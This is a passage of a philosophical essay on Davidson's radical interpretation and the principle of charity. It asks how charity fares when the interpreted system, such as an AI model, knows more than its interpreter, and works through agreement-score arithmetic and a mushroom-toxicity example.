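# Charity and radical interpretation when the interpreted system knows more than the interpreter

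## What do radical interpretation and the principle of charity ask an interpreter to do?

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a speaker means and believes, starting with no knowledge of either. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) gave the task its name and, in papers from 1973 onwards, made it central to a theory of language. His solution depends on the principle of charity, the principle that an interpreter should choose the reading on which the speaker is right about most things. Some philosophers treat this principle as sensible advice to translators, while others treat it as part of what makes words mean what they do.

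An interpreter has to judge whether a speaker is right by consulting the interpreter's own beliefs. This does little harm between two people with a similar education, because being right and agreeing with the interpreter mostly coincide. But a better-informed system, meaning a person or machine that is right about more than the interpreter is, can be right when it disagrees with the interpreter. AI models already fit that description in some fields, and their developers want to know what the models represent as true. Whether the principle of charity can help depends on what it requires and why Davidson thought no interpreter could do without it.

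### Two unknowns

A sentence that a speaker accepts as true is called a held-true sentence. Speakers accept a sentence because of both what it means and what they believe. A German speaker, for example, accepts "Es regnet" because the words mean that it is raining and because the speaker looks out of the window and believes that it is. A listener who does not know the language observes only the acceptance, which Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, called "the vector of two forces". The listener cannot work out the meaning or the belief from the acceptance alone, just as a boat's drift alone is not enough to work out the wind or the current.

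The listener also cannot work out meaning first and belief afterwards, because any meaning will fit the record if the speaker's beliefs are odd enough. If "Es regnet" meant that the sun is shining, a German speaker who accepts the sentence in every downpour and rejects it on every fine day would have false beliefs about the weather all year round. The hypothesis is silly, but the record of acceptances does not rule it out, and only an assumption about the speaker's beliefs can. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, describes the resulting circle and quotes Davidson's recipe for escaping it, "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied". Charity is the method that holds belief steady, by presuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, so that the interpreter can work on meaning.

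Davidson chose holding-true as the basic evidence because an interpreter can recognise the attitude without knowing what the sentence means. It is also a single attitude that a speaker can take towards any sentence, so the interpreter does not have to distinguish between hopes, suspicions and convictions at the start. Davidson admitted that a fuller theory would include other attitudes, such as wishing a sentence true or intending to make it true. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, accordingly describes the evidence as the sentences a speaker holds true, or prefers true, and the circumstances in which they do so.

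### Quine's field linguist

The set-up goes back to Davidson's mentor, W. V. Quine, whose *Word and Object* (1960) introduced the thought experiment of radical translation. A field linguist arrives among people whose language has no known relatives. With no dictionary or bilingual helper, she must write a manual for translating any of the language's endlessly many sentences into English. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai!" The linguist would be ready to say "Lo, a rabbit!" if she saw the same thing, so she tentatively adopts that as the translation. She then tries the sentence out in other situations and notes when people assent and when they dissent.

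According to Siantonas's (2023) doctoral thesis on charity, Quine described the situations in minimal terms, pairing sentences with patterns of sensory stimulation. The evidence for "Gavagai!" therefore consists of light striking the speaker's eyes and the speaker's readiness to assent. The linguist uses the same kind of evidence to translate logical words. If adding a certain word to a sentence regularly turns assent into dissent, the linguist translates that word as "not".

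Quine already presumed something in the speaker's favour. When a translation has people asserting obvious falsehoods, he advised suspecting the translation, because a speaker's "silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, reads this remark as a rule of thumb about probabilities. Ten years after making it, Quine took a firmer line on logic. He argued that if people assent to a compound sentence but reject one of its parts, that counts against translating the joining word as "and", and that a translator who reasons this way has built ordinary logic into the manual from the outset. He saw nothing wrong with this, because translation needs some evidence and no better kind is available.

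Davidson kept Quine's field linguist but gave her a different task. A translation manual pairs sentences with sentences, and someone could learn the whole pairing without understanding either language. Davidson wanted to describe knowledge that would be enough for understanding. His linguist is therefore an interpreter, who uses her own language to say what the world has to be like for each of the speaker's sentences to be true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Quine's translator mentions English sentences, whereas Davidson's interpreter uses them to talk about rabbits. Davidson also dropped the special role Quine gave to sensory stimulation. His interpreter relates "Gavagai!" to the rabbit itself, which she and the speaker can both see.

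### From "Es regnet" to a theory of German

What the world has to be like for a sentence to be true is the sentence's truth condition. Davidson's 1973 paper, also called *Radical Interpretation*, explains how to find one with the example of a German speaker, Kurt. The interpreter starts by keeping a record. One entry might read: on Saturday at noon rain was falling where Kurt stood, and Kurt held "Es regnet" true. Other entries cover other speakers and other days, including dry days on which people reject the sentence. Given enough of them, the interpreter generalises:

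(1) A German speaker *x* holds "Es regnet" true at time *t* if and only if it is raining near *x* at *t*.

This is still a statement about the attitudes of German speakers. The interpreter now takes it as support for a statement about the sentence:

(2) "Es regnet", coming from speaker *x* at time *t*, is true if and only if it is raining near *x* at *t*.

Line (2) replaces "holds true" with "is true", and charity permits the change. A record of what Germans accept supports (2) only if Germans are usually right about whether it is raining, and the interpreter checks whether they are by looking at the weather herself.

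One sentence does not make a language. People have finite memories, yet they understand sentences they have never met before, and Davidson concluded that a language must have a compositional structure: the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and the way they fit together. A theory of German must therefore start from a finite list of words and rules and yield a truth condition for every German sentence. Davidson found the right form in the work of the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown in the 1930s how to define truth for formal languages. A fragment of such a theory might contain these axioms:

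- "Schnee" refers to snow.
- A thing satisfies "x ist weiss" if and only if it is white.
- A sentence that joins two sentences with "und" is true if and only if both of them are true.

With a rule for combining a name with a predicate, the interpreter can derive that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Philosophers call a result of this form a T-sentence. The same axioms, along with (2), give a truth condition for "Schnee ist weiss und es regnet", even if the interpreter has never heard it. Here, "translation" covers any systematic rule that gives each of a speaker's sentences a meaning in the interpreter's language, whether it takes Quine's form or Davidson's.

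Tarski defined truth by assuming that the sentence on the right of each T-sentence translated the one on the left. Davidson instead took truth as understood and hoped to derive meaning from it. *Davidson*, a commentary on an online philosophy forum, lays out a rough order for the interpreter's work. She first looks for the structure of elementary logic in the speaker's language (names, predicates, "and", "not", "all"), then for expressions such as "I" and "now", whose reference shifts with the occasion, and then interprets whatever is left. The result is not final at any stage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the interpreter uses provisional meanings to correct her view of the speaker's beliefs, then uses the corrected beliefs to adjust the meanings, and repeats this until both settle.

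A well-known objection to explaining meaning in terms of truth is that a T-sentence can be correct without giving the meaning of the sentence it describes. Since grass is green and snow is white, it is correct that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, but that isn't what the German sentence means. Davidson answered that T-sentences have to be judged as part of a theory. A theory that produces this one must have a mistake in its axioms, perhaps assigning grass to "Schnee", and the mistake will show when speakers point at a snowdrift and say "Das ist Schnee!" T-sentences also have to behave like laws. If snow were black and grass still green, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false, but according to the deviant T-sentence it would be true.

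The reply rules out the crude cases but leaves subtler ones. Davidson agreed with Quine that several theories may account for all the evidence equally well while assigning different meanings to the same words. Quine inferred that there is no fact about what the words mean. Davidson compared the rival theories to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature, and held that meaning is the structure the theories share.

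### World models

A world model is the internal representation a system uses to predict what will happen and what its own actions would do. Its ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties used to describe the world. An old-fashioned chess program represents squares, pieces and legal moves. A numerical weather model represents pressure, temperature and humidity at points on a grid, and it can forecast a storm without having any single variable that stands for the storm. Programmers wrote the ontologies of both systems and can look them up. They can't look up the ontology of a neural network trained on data, because training, rather than the programmer, determines which internal states the network uses and what those states track.

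Suppose researchers find a state in a forecasting network that switches on before most wet afternoons and a few dry ones. They might say that the state represents coming rain and that the network was wrong on the dry days. Or they might say that it represents humidity above a certain level and that the network was right every time. The record of when the state switched on fits both interpretations. Like the listener with Kurt, the researchers have the combined result of what the state represents and what the network takes to be so, and they want to know each separately.

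Researchers studying a network are worse off than Kurt's interpreter in one respect. Kurt can nod to show that he accepts a sentence, but a network's internal state comes with no such sign. Researchers have to show that the state works like a held-true sentence, which means at least that the network relies on it in making predictions or choosing actions, as a person relies on a belief. Even if the network writes English, Davidson would have warned against assuming that its words mean what a human reader's words mean, for "interpretation is domestic as well as foreign". Neighbours have to interpret each other too, and differ from radical interpreters only in having far more evidence.

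### Wilson's Caesar and Davidson's rule

The phrase "principle of charity" comes from N. L. Wilson, who in 1959 asked how a proper name comes to refer to one thing rather than another. Wilson imagined a speaker called Charles who makes only five statements containing the name "Caesar". Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar), and married Boudica, the British queen. The interpreter understands all of Charles's other words but knows no Roman history. She checks every individual in the universe and finds that nobody fits all five descriptions, though one man fits the first four and another married Boudica.

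Under Wilson's rule, she picks the individual who will "make the largest possible number of Charles' statements true". So "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar, and Charles is wrong about Caesar's wife. There is a fact about which of the five statements is false only once the rule has settled whom Charles is talking about.

Under the rule, only the truth of Charles's opinions matters, not how he came by them or whether he is reasonable or well informed. Siantonas imagines that Charles once memorised eight sentences about Caesar, half of them false, and has luckily forgotten most of the false ones. Wilson's interpreter would still reach the same verdict.

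Counting is difficult outside such a small example. Someone who believes that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than two, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on without end. Davidson cited the infinite number of beliefs as a reason for speaking of optimising agreement where others spoke of maximising it. Jackman, who defends a version of Wilson's rule, gives beliefs different weights. One belief outweighs another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of the two was false. So an interpretation is no longer charitable if it makes two passing remarks true but a central conviction false.

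Wilson's interpreter knew the language except for one name, but Davidson's starts with no familiar words, so the rule has to cover the whole language at once. Davidson told her to assign truth conditions that "actually obtain (in our own opinion) just when the speaker holds those sentences true", as far as possible and subject to the simplicity of the resulting theory, hunches about the speaker's upbringing, and what she knows about explicable errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia article distinguishes two demands within the rule. The speaker's beliefs should be logically coherent, and they should be about the things in the world that cause them, especially when they are formed by looking and listening.

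The rule is flexible mainly because it allows for "explicable error". Jackman discusses a walker who regularly mistakes drips from air conditioners for rain. An interpreter who looked only at those occasions would make the walker's "It is raining" true by taking it to mean that rain or condensation is falling. But the walker presumably also holds that rain comes from clouds and wets the whole street, and the wider meaning would make those sentences false. The more charitable reading of the language as a whole is that "rain" means rain and the walker has made a mistake that anyone walking under an air conditioner might make. In other cases, the better reading is that the speaker means something different by a word, as with Davidson's sailing companion, who calls a ketch a yawl and probably just uses the word differently.

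An interpreter can find a mistake explicable only if she can recognise it as a mistake. Davidson concedes this in the parenthesis in his rule. The interpreter has only her own view of what is true to work from, and philosophers have often set aside the difference between that view and the truth. Jackman does so openly, assuming "for simplicity's sake" that the interpreter's picture of the world is accurate, so that agreement with her and truth can be treated as interchangeable.

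### Why Davidson thought charity unavoidable

Davidson gave two reasons for the rule. The earlier one, from the 1973 paper, is that if no interpretation reveals beliefs that are "largely consistent and true by our own standards", the interpreter has no reason to suppose that the creature has beliefs or is saying anything. Suppose Kurt accepts "Es regnet" in rain and sunshine alike, his other sentences bear no more relation to what is going on, and he accepts many sentences along with their negations. Nothing in his behaviour connects any sentence with the weather or anything else, so an observer who said that Kurt had many false beliefs could not say what they were about.

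The conclusion is about what reasons an interpreter has, so one can accept it and still allow that the creature might have beliefs. The forum commentary *Davidson* gives the example of dolphins, which might be rational but hold beliefs so unlike human ones that no human could translate them. People would then have no grounds for calling dolphins rational or for denying it. Because the standards in Davidson's sentence are "our own", the argument as it stands covers a creature with no detectable tendency to be right. A creature whose successes the interpreter cannot check would look much the same to her.

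In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson added another reason for charity: even a false belief is about a thing only if the believer has "endless true beliefs about the subject matter" (quoted in Stoutland, *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*). Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge, when the carton is empty, has a false belief about milk and a fridge. We can describe the mistake this way because the person also correctly believes that milk is a drink, that fridges keep food cold, that cartons hold liquids, and much else. The fewer of these true beliefs they have, the less clear it is that the mistake is about milk. Davidson applied this to the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. The earth is a large, cool, solid body that circles a hot star, and if they believed none of this, it is not certain that their belief was about the earth.

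The milk example is more persuasive than the flat-earth example. People who knew nothing of the solar system still knew that the earth was under their feet, that crops grew in it, and that it went on past the next hill. Most readers will feel that this was enough for their mistaken beliefs to be about the earth. A stronger challenge comes from Saul Kripke's work on names. In the case Jackman recounts, speakers could go on referring to Gödel even if everything they believed about him were false of him and true of somebody else, because their use of the name traces back to Gödel. If so, a thought can still be about its subject despite a great deal of error. Jackman replies that speakers who use names in this way are themselves committed to letting a name's history determine what it refers to, and this commitment is among the beliefs that charity should make true. The reply saves charity, but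 only by giving more weight to beliefs about how names work and less to beliefs about Gödel.

Jackman also argues that even if Davidson has shown that anyone with beliefs must have mostly true ones, many different translations might meet that standard. Davidson's argument gives the interpreter no reason to prefer the one that makes the most of the speaker's beliefs true. This is a good objection. It removes some of the support for eliminating as much disagreement as possible, but leaves in place the weaker claim that a speaker cannot be wrong about nearly everything.

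Davidson wrote that charity is "not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory". He argued that it makes no sense for an interpreter to worry at the start that she is badly mistaken in presuming speakers to be mostly right, because until she has matched the speaker's sentences with some of her own, "there are no mistakes to make". Charles's fifth statement is a small example. Nobody could call it false before settling on a referent for "Caesar", and settling on one took charity. The interpreter can still correct any particular belief she ascribes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson exempted only the presumption itself, because every correction depends on it.

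This is a stronger claim than Quine's remark about silliness, and Davidson used it to argue, among other things, that nobody could recognise a language as wholly untranslatable. *Charity Goes Deep* accepts that the principle is not optional and draws on the philosopher Stanley Cavell for a deeper explanation of why. For Davidson, a good interpreter can still find disagreements. The purpose of the method, on this view, is "to make meaningful disagreement possible", which requires enough common ground for the two parties to be disagreeing about the same thing.

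### Lewis and the physical facts

Davidson's interpreter can use only what anyone nearby could observe, namely which sentences people hold true and what is happening around them at the time. This restriction follows from Davidson's view that people learn language by watching and listening to one another. A meaning that no amount of such evidence could reveal would play no part in communication.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter much more information. He imagined someone who wants to understand a man called Karl and starts with all the physical facts about him. These include how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the masses and charges of his particles, and his entire physical history. They also include what depends causally on what, and so what Karl would have done if things had gone differently. The interpreter has to work out from these facts what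 Karl believes and desires and what his sentences mean.

Lewis was asking how the physical facts settle the facts about Karl's mind. The all-knowing investigator makes that question vivid and was not meant as a method anyone could use. In Lewis's account, the physical facts settle the mental ones through six principles drawn from common sense about persons, one of which is charity. Another requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, so if his arm goes up, raising it must have been worth doing given what he believes and wants. A further principle ties the meanings of his sentences to conventions of truthfulness among the people he talks to, and another requires a theory of his language that can be stated finitely and reasonably simply.

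Davidson's task is a smaller problem within Lewis's. The interpreter is given Karl's beliefs as Karl would state them in his own language, and has to find out what those sentences mean and how to express the beliefs in the interpreter's language. Lewis doubted that this smaller problem has a definite answer by itself. He thought it puts too much weight on what people say and neglects the beliefs that show in what they do. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, using all the evidence Karl has had and all of his behaviour, with speech as just one kind of behaviour, and then work out what Karl's words mean. Lewis was more hopeful about the larger problem than Quine or Davidson. If someone proved that two quite different interpretations of Karl fitted every constraint perfectly, Lewis would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints.

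Researchers who study a neural network have something close to Lewis's evidence. They can store every number in the network, record each internal state as it runs, and run it again with one state altered to see what changes. No field linguist could do this to Kurt. But the researchers may lack relevant facts about other systems. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis conceded that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as though Karl were the only one of his kind. Facts about other people help determine what is going on in Karl, and it is not obvious which other systems should play that role for a new kind of machine.

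Lewis's interpreter needs the principle of charity even with complete physical evidence. Lewis wrote that the interpreter should attribute to Karl, the person being interpreted, the beliefs he ought to have, allowing for errors that his evidence and training would naturally have led him into. Lewis anticipated the objection that this standard is merely the interpreter's opinion. He agreed that it is, and replied that the alternative would be to go by an opinion the interpreter doesn't hold.

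## What happens to charity when the system is right and the interpreter is wrong?

Ketches and yawls are sailing boats with two masts, the smaller one towards the stern. The small mast stands ahead of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl, which is hard to see from a distance. In Davidson's example, you watch a ketch sail by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Your companion may have misjudged where the small mast is and formed a false belief about the boat. But if his eyes are good and he has a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he uses the word "yawl" differently from you.

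It may also be that the boat is a yawl and you have misjudged the mast. Davidson does not consider this, because he tells the reader from the start that the boat is a ketch. That is fair in an example about another person's words, but an interpreter on the quay has only her own impression and her companion's remark. If he builds boats for a living and she only recently learned to tell a ketch from a yawl, the mistake is probably hers.

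Under charity, the interpreter cannot say at the outset that she is wrong and her companion is right. Davidson and Lewis both admitted that she judges what is true by her own opinion. She thinks the boat is a ketch, so she can attribute her companion's disagreement to his eyesight or his vocabulary. How much this harms her translation depends on how often she is wrong and what her mistakes have in common.

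### Counting agreements

Suppose an interpreter applied charity as a plain count. The agreement score of a translation is the share of sentences on which, under that translation, the system and the interpreter give the same verdict. Take a long list of yes/no questions, and let the interpreter be right on a share *h* of them and the system on a share *s*. Assume that their errors are independent, so that a question the interpreter gets wrong is no more likely than any other to defeat the system. Under the correct translation they agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. The correct translation therefore scores

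*hs* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*).

If the interpreter is right on 80% of the questions and the system on 99%, the score is 0.792 + 0.002, or 0.794. An interpreter who blamed the system for every disagreement would conclude that the system was right about 79% of the time. If the system never makes a mistake, the score is *h*, the interpreter's own accuracy, because every disagreement is then her mistake.

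This makes the system look much worse than it is, but it doesn't lead her to the wrong translation, because she chooses the translation with the highest score, even if that score isn't perfect. If she matched the system's sentences with her own at random, and "yes" and "no" were equally common, she would score about 0.5. The correct translation scores well above that. As long as people are right about most of the questions, the gap grows as the system knows more, which makes the correct translation easier to find. If the system were only as accurate as she is, right on 80% of the questions, the correct translation would score only 0.68.

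When the system is mostly right, charity favors a reversed translation over the correct one once *h* falls below one half. Suppose the interpreter is right on 30% of the questions about some subject and the system is right on all of them. The correct translation scores 0.3. If she swaps a predicate for its opposite, so that the system's word for "harmful" is translated as "helpful", every disagreement becomes an agreement and vice versa, and the score rises to 0.7. If she goes by the score, she will take the system's warnings for recommendations. In general, the correct translation scores one half plus (2*h* − 1)(2*s* − 1)/2, so it loses to its opposite whenever one party is right more than half the time and the other less than half.

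People who guessed would be right about half the time, so to be right only 30% of the time they need a false theory. Physicians had one for centuries, when they bled patients for many illnesses that bleeding made worse. If they had asked a system that was always right whether bleeding was harmful for each illness, they might well have found more agreement by reading its "yes" as "no" and its "no" as "yes".

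The system's errors are seldom independent of the interpreter's. A system that learned from human writing may repeat human mistakes, and it then agrees with an interpreter who makes them too. If the system and the interpreter are each right on 80% of the questions and make exactly the same mistakes, the correct translation scores 1, although a fifth of what they agree on is false. If they never err on the same question, it scores 0.6. In the essays collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), Davidson allows that two people can understand each other on the basis of shared false beliefs, but he uses an imaginary omniscient interpreter to argue that this cannot be the rule.

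When a system is nearly always right, the errors it shares with the interpreter make little difference to the score. If *s* is 0.99 and *h* is 0.8, the score lies between 0.79 and 0.81 however the errors fall. Whether the interpreter's own errors resemble one another matters far more. She can remove them all by adjusting the meaning of one word if they share a feature she can see, but not if they are scattered over unrelated questions.

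### Forty poisonous mushrooms

Imagine a system that has sorted 100 kinds of mushroom and applies an internal label, T, to the forty that are poisonous. The other sixty are harmless. The system uses T to decide what to keep out of food, and the right translation of T is "poisonous". The interpreter is right about ninety kinds but believes the other ten, all poisonous, are safe to eat. These ten are the only kinds with white gills, the thin ribs under the cap.

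| Kinds of mushroom | Number | Does the system apply T? | Does the interpreter think them poisonous? | Does she think them poisonous or white-gilled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous, darker gills | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisonous, white gills | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless, darker gills | 60 | No | No | No |

If she translates T as "poisonous", she and the system agree about 90 kinds. If she translates it as "poisonous or white-gilled", they agree about all 100. If she relies on the agreement score alone, she chooses the second translation and misinterprets the system. She makes this mistake even though her overall accuracy is 90%, far above the level at which a reversed translation becomes attractive, so a high *h* is not enough to prevent it.

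There are three ways this can turn out. The interpreter may translate T as "poisonous" and read ten true beliefs as errors. She may instead adopt the longer meaning and no longer attribute those beliefs to the system, which removes the disagreement. If the system then applies T to a white-gilled kind, she thinks she has learned something she could see by turning the mushroom over. Or she may translate T as "poisonous", treat the ten verdicts as a reason to doubt her own opinion, and send the mushrooms to a laboratory. After the results, "poisonous" also scores 100, because she has changed her mind about the ten kinds.

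The interpreter faces the same danger when she eats the mushrooms whether she reads the system's true beliefs as errors or translates them to agree with her own. But if she records them as errors, she has a list of ten supposed mistakes, all about white-gilled mushrooms, and a colleague who sees it may wonder whether they are mistakes at all. The longer translation, which removes the disagreement, produces no such list. So for anyone hoping to learn from a better-informed system, a translation that makes it look careless is less dangerous than one that makes it agree with everything they already think.

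Replacing the interpreter's opinion with the truth would not fix the rule in this case. Every white-gilled kind on the list is poisonous, so "poisonous or white-gilled" is true of the same forty kinds as "poisonous", and the system is right 100 times out of 100 on either reading. An interpreter who knew all the facts about the mushrooms would still need some other reason to prefer the shorter meaning.

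### What the label responds to and what the system does with it

*Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic* (Eelink 2014) discusses an extreme version of this tie from the philosophers Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig. Suppose a theory of English says that "snores" applies to people if and only if they snore and some truth of logic holds. Since a truth of logic always holds, the theory gives every sentence about snoring the correct truth value, yet nobody means anything about logic by "snores". Eelink thinks the interpreter needs a causal constraint to rule out such theories. The interpreter has to find out what typically causes speakers to accept a sentence, and no truth of logic causes anyone to accept that Peter snores.

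The same constraint can separate the two readings of T. An experimenter could paint the gills of a harmless mushroom white and show it to the system. If T means "poisonous or white-gilled", the system should apply T to the mushroom and keep doing so even after a chemical analysis shows that it is harmless. If T means "poisonous", the system should withhold T, or withdraw it after seeing the analysis if it had first taken the white gills as a sign of poison.

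Until someone runs such a test, the causal constraint favours the wrong reading, because an interpreter can name only causes she believes are present. Davidson's interpreter builds truth conditions from the circumstances she recognises, and in the ten disputed cases she recognises white gills. She does not think these mushrooms contain poison, so she can hardly suppose that poison caused the system to apply T to them.

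She learns more by watching what the system does with the label, which is to keep all forty kinds out of food. If T means "poisonous", a single aim, not to harm the people who eat the food, explains all forty exclusions. If T means "poisonous or white-gilled", that aim explains only thirty, and she has to credit the system with a separate dislike of white gills to explain the rest. In a footnote, Davidson says he has come to think it essential to include the speaker's desires in radical interpretation from the start, and here her choice between the two meanings depends mostly on them. A determined interpreter could keep adding odd desires, but she would soon need a lot of them, since a dislike of white gills does not explain why the system calls an ambulance when a guest eats a white-gilled mushroom.

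The desires bring the two parts of charity into conflict. The interpreter would choose the longer meaning to make as many of the system's beliefs as possible true in her own opinion, but to make its behaviour coherent she would choose "poisonous" and attribute to it ten beliefs she regards as false. Amoretti and colleagues describe this kind of conflict and note that an interpreter may have to ascribe false beliefs, or beliefs very different from her own, to preserve the speaker's overall rationality. In the mushroom case, preserving rationality gives her the right translation but leaves her thinking that the system is wrong.

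Under Davidson's rule, the interpreter should also consider simplicity, and "poisonous" is simpler than "poisonous or white-gilled". He doesn't say how much weight simplicity should get against agreement, and the outcome depends on that weight. Suppose the interpreter counts each extra clause in a definition as equivalent to five disagreements. She adds "or white-gilled" because that one clause removes ten disagreements. Now suppose that the ten kinds she is wrong about have no visible feature in common. She would need a separate clause for each, equivalent to fifty disagreements in total, to remove the same ten, so she would keep "poisonous" as the meaning.

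If she counts each clause as equivalent to anywhere between one and ten disagreements, she keeps the correct meaning when her mistakes are scattered and loses it when they share a feature. This is awkward because mistakes about a technical subject often share a feature. Many come from applying a false rule, which here might be that mushrooms with white gills are safe.

Simplicity also depends on the words the interpreter already has. If cooks in her region used one word for every mushroom they refuse to handle, either because it is poisonous or because its white gills spoil the look of a dish, she could state either meaning in one word.

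### What Davidson could say in reply

An interpreter of a real speaker has far more evidence than a hundred verdicts about mushrooms, and Davidson would insist that the two agree about most of it. He argued that nobody can have a belief about something without many true beliefs about it. If so, a system with beliefs about poison must also know a good deal about swallowing, illness and death, and the interpreter knows most of that too. According to the abstract of Davidson's *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics* (2001), error and disagreement can therefore only be local.

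This is a good reply to the case of the reversed predicate. Suppose the physicians ask their perfect system 1,000 questions about whether things are harmful. A hundred are about bleeding, and the physicians are right on 30 of them. The other 900 are about spoiled food, falls from ladders, splints for broken legs and so on, and they are right on 855 of those. The correct translation of "harmful" now scores 885 out of 1,000, while the reversed translation scores 115, so nobody would consider the reversed one.

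The reply is much weaker against a translation with a local exception. Suppose the physicians read the system's word as "harmful" everywhere except in sentences about bleeding, where they read it as "helpful". They score 70 on the bleeding questions and 855 on the rest, for a total of 925, which is 40 more than the correct translation scores. Adding commonplaces raises both scores equally, so the gap stays at 40. Only the clumsiness of the exception counts against this translation, and as with the white gills, one exception is enough to cover the entire subject on which the physicians are mistaken.

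Some commonplaces help more because they contain the disputed word. Suppose the system accepts the sentence that people who eat T mushrooms fall ill. If T means "poisonous", the interpreter agrees. If T means "poisonous or white-gilled", she has to call the sentence false, since she thinks people can eat white-gilled mushrooms without falling ill. Ten particular sentences will still outnumber a few general ones like this, but Davidson did not give every sentence equal weight. In *Davidson's Holism*, Malpas quotes Davidson's advice that "agreement on laws and regularities usually matters more than agreement on cases". Davidson adds that agreement about things anyone can observe is worth more than agreement about hidden or inferred matters.

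Both pieces of advice favour the correct translation of T. The sentence about falling ill states a regularity, so disagreement about it counts heavily against a translation. A mushroom's poison, unlike its gills, is hidden, so disagreement about which kinds are poisonous counts for little. This seems to me Davidson's strongest defence against the mushroom case, and it doesn't require the interpreter to know anything she doesn't already know.

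Malpas is less impressed by the advice as a method. It leaves the interpreter to decide what counts as observable and how much more the regularities matter, and Malpas thinks those decisions vary with the subject and cannot follow a formula. Malpas also says that charity advises the interpreter to assume agreement on the beliefs most relevant to what she is trying to understand. Someone interpreting a Romanian goatherd may presuppose many shared beliefs about goats and mountains, but none about the price of coffee in New York. This advice creates a difficulty specific to better-informed systems, because people consult them about the subjects on which the systems know more than they do. If people follow it, they assume agreement where their own beliefs are least reliable.

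Davidson wrote that there is no useful way to count beliefs, so he would also reject the agreement score as a way of stating his principle. The mushroom case supports him. The interpreter and the system agree on 90 of the 100 kinds. But if the white-gilled kinds make up 60 of every 100 mushrooms in the local wood, the two agree on only 40 of every 100 mushrooms they pick there. The score depends on whether we count kinds or mushrooms, even though the system's beliefs and the meaning of T are the same in both counts.

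Davidson tells the interpreter to make the speaker as intelligible as possible overall, and to accept some explicable errors if that lets her find the speaker right elsewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the interpreter has more room to do this when a sentence is further from direct observation, because a reasonable speaker could then have come to accept something the interpreter thinks false in more ways.

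This is better advice than maximising a score, and an interpreter who follows it will probably translate T correctly. But she will also look for an explanation of the ten errors she thinks she has found, and she will easily find one. Perhaps the system learned that several close relatives of these mushrooms are poisonous and generalised too far. That explanation is sensible and fits everything she knows, but the system had made no mistake. Interpreters have the most freedom to find explicable errors in sentences far from observation, and those are often the sentences on which they have most to learn from a better-informed system.

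Davidson's method allows the interpreter to change her own mind. Davidson says that people give a difference of opinion more "clarity and bite" by enlarging the background they share. The interpreter shares a large body of beliefs about food, illness and fungi with the system, so their disagreement about ten kinds of mushroom is clear. Charity helps her identify that disagreement, and she can then use ordinary inquiry to decide which of them is right.

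This seems right, but Davidson does not treat the two parties alike. The interpreter presumes that the speaker's beliefs are true as a body, and need not presume that any particular one is. But each person has to presume, to some degree, that each of their own beliefs is true, and more strongly the better the belief fits with the rest. So when the interpreter and the system disagree about a single kind of mushroom, she starts with a presumption in favour of her own belief, while the system's belief has only a share of the presumption in favour of its beliefs as a whole. Because her presumption comes in degrees, enough evidence will overturn it, and how much is enough is a question about probabilities. Davidson says that the shared background allows an interpreter to accuse others of error. It would equally allow her to conclude that she is wrong, but he does not say what should prompt her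 to do so.

The interpreter can revise her opinion later only if her translation preserves the disagreement. If she has recorded ten of the system's answers as errors, she can go back and check them. But if she has translated its term as "poisonous or white-gilled", the system's answers will match her beliefs about every kind, and she will have no reason to send anything to a laboratory.

Davidson's most radical claim also applies to the choice between those two translations. He holds that when other people think differently from us, "no general principle, or appeal to evidence, can force us" to locate the difference in beliefs rather than in concepts. On this view, an interpreter could say either that the system shares her concept of poison and disagrees with her about ten kinds, or that it has a different concept and doesn't disagree with her at all. Malpas similarly holds that charity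 will exclude clearly implausible interpretations but will seldom decide between serious rivals.

Choosing between the two interpretations would be harmless if they were like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, since anyone can convert a temperature from one scale to the other without losing information. The two readings of T are like this only if an interpreter can make up for the longer meaning elsewhere in her theory, by attributing to the system a dislike of white gills and a habit of calling ambulances for people who have eaten them, and by explaining what it does with painted mushrooms. She is never forced to give up the longer meaning, because she can always add something more, but the evidence soon makes one reading much more reasonable than the other. Davidson relies on this kind of judgement when he says which explanation of the yawl remark is more plausible.

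His claim is more worrying when evidence is thin. An interpreter who has seen only the hundred verdicts can defend either reading, and the one with perfect agreement will look better to her. On the quay, she could ask her companion what makes a boat a yawl. If he answers that the small mast stands behind the rudder post, he uses the word as she does, so one of them has misjudged the mast, and his definition gives her no reason to assume it was him.

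## Does the principle of humanity cope better with a better-informed system?

Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), published the same year as Davidson's "Radical Interpretation". The principle doesn't require speakers to be right. An interpreter who follows it chooses the translation on which the speaker's beliefs, desires and surroundings are related to one another as her own are. If a sensible person in the speaker's position would be wrong, the best translation makes the speaker wrong too.

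The rule might also help when the speaker is right and the interpreter is wrong. A sensible person with a microscope will be right about some things that an interpreter without one gets wrong. So the interpreter could accept that a system disagrees with her because it is in a better position to know. How far she can apply the rule in this way depends on why the system is in a better position.

### Predicting people by analogy

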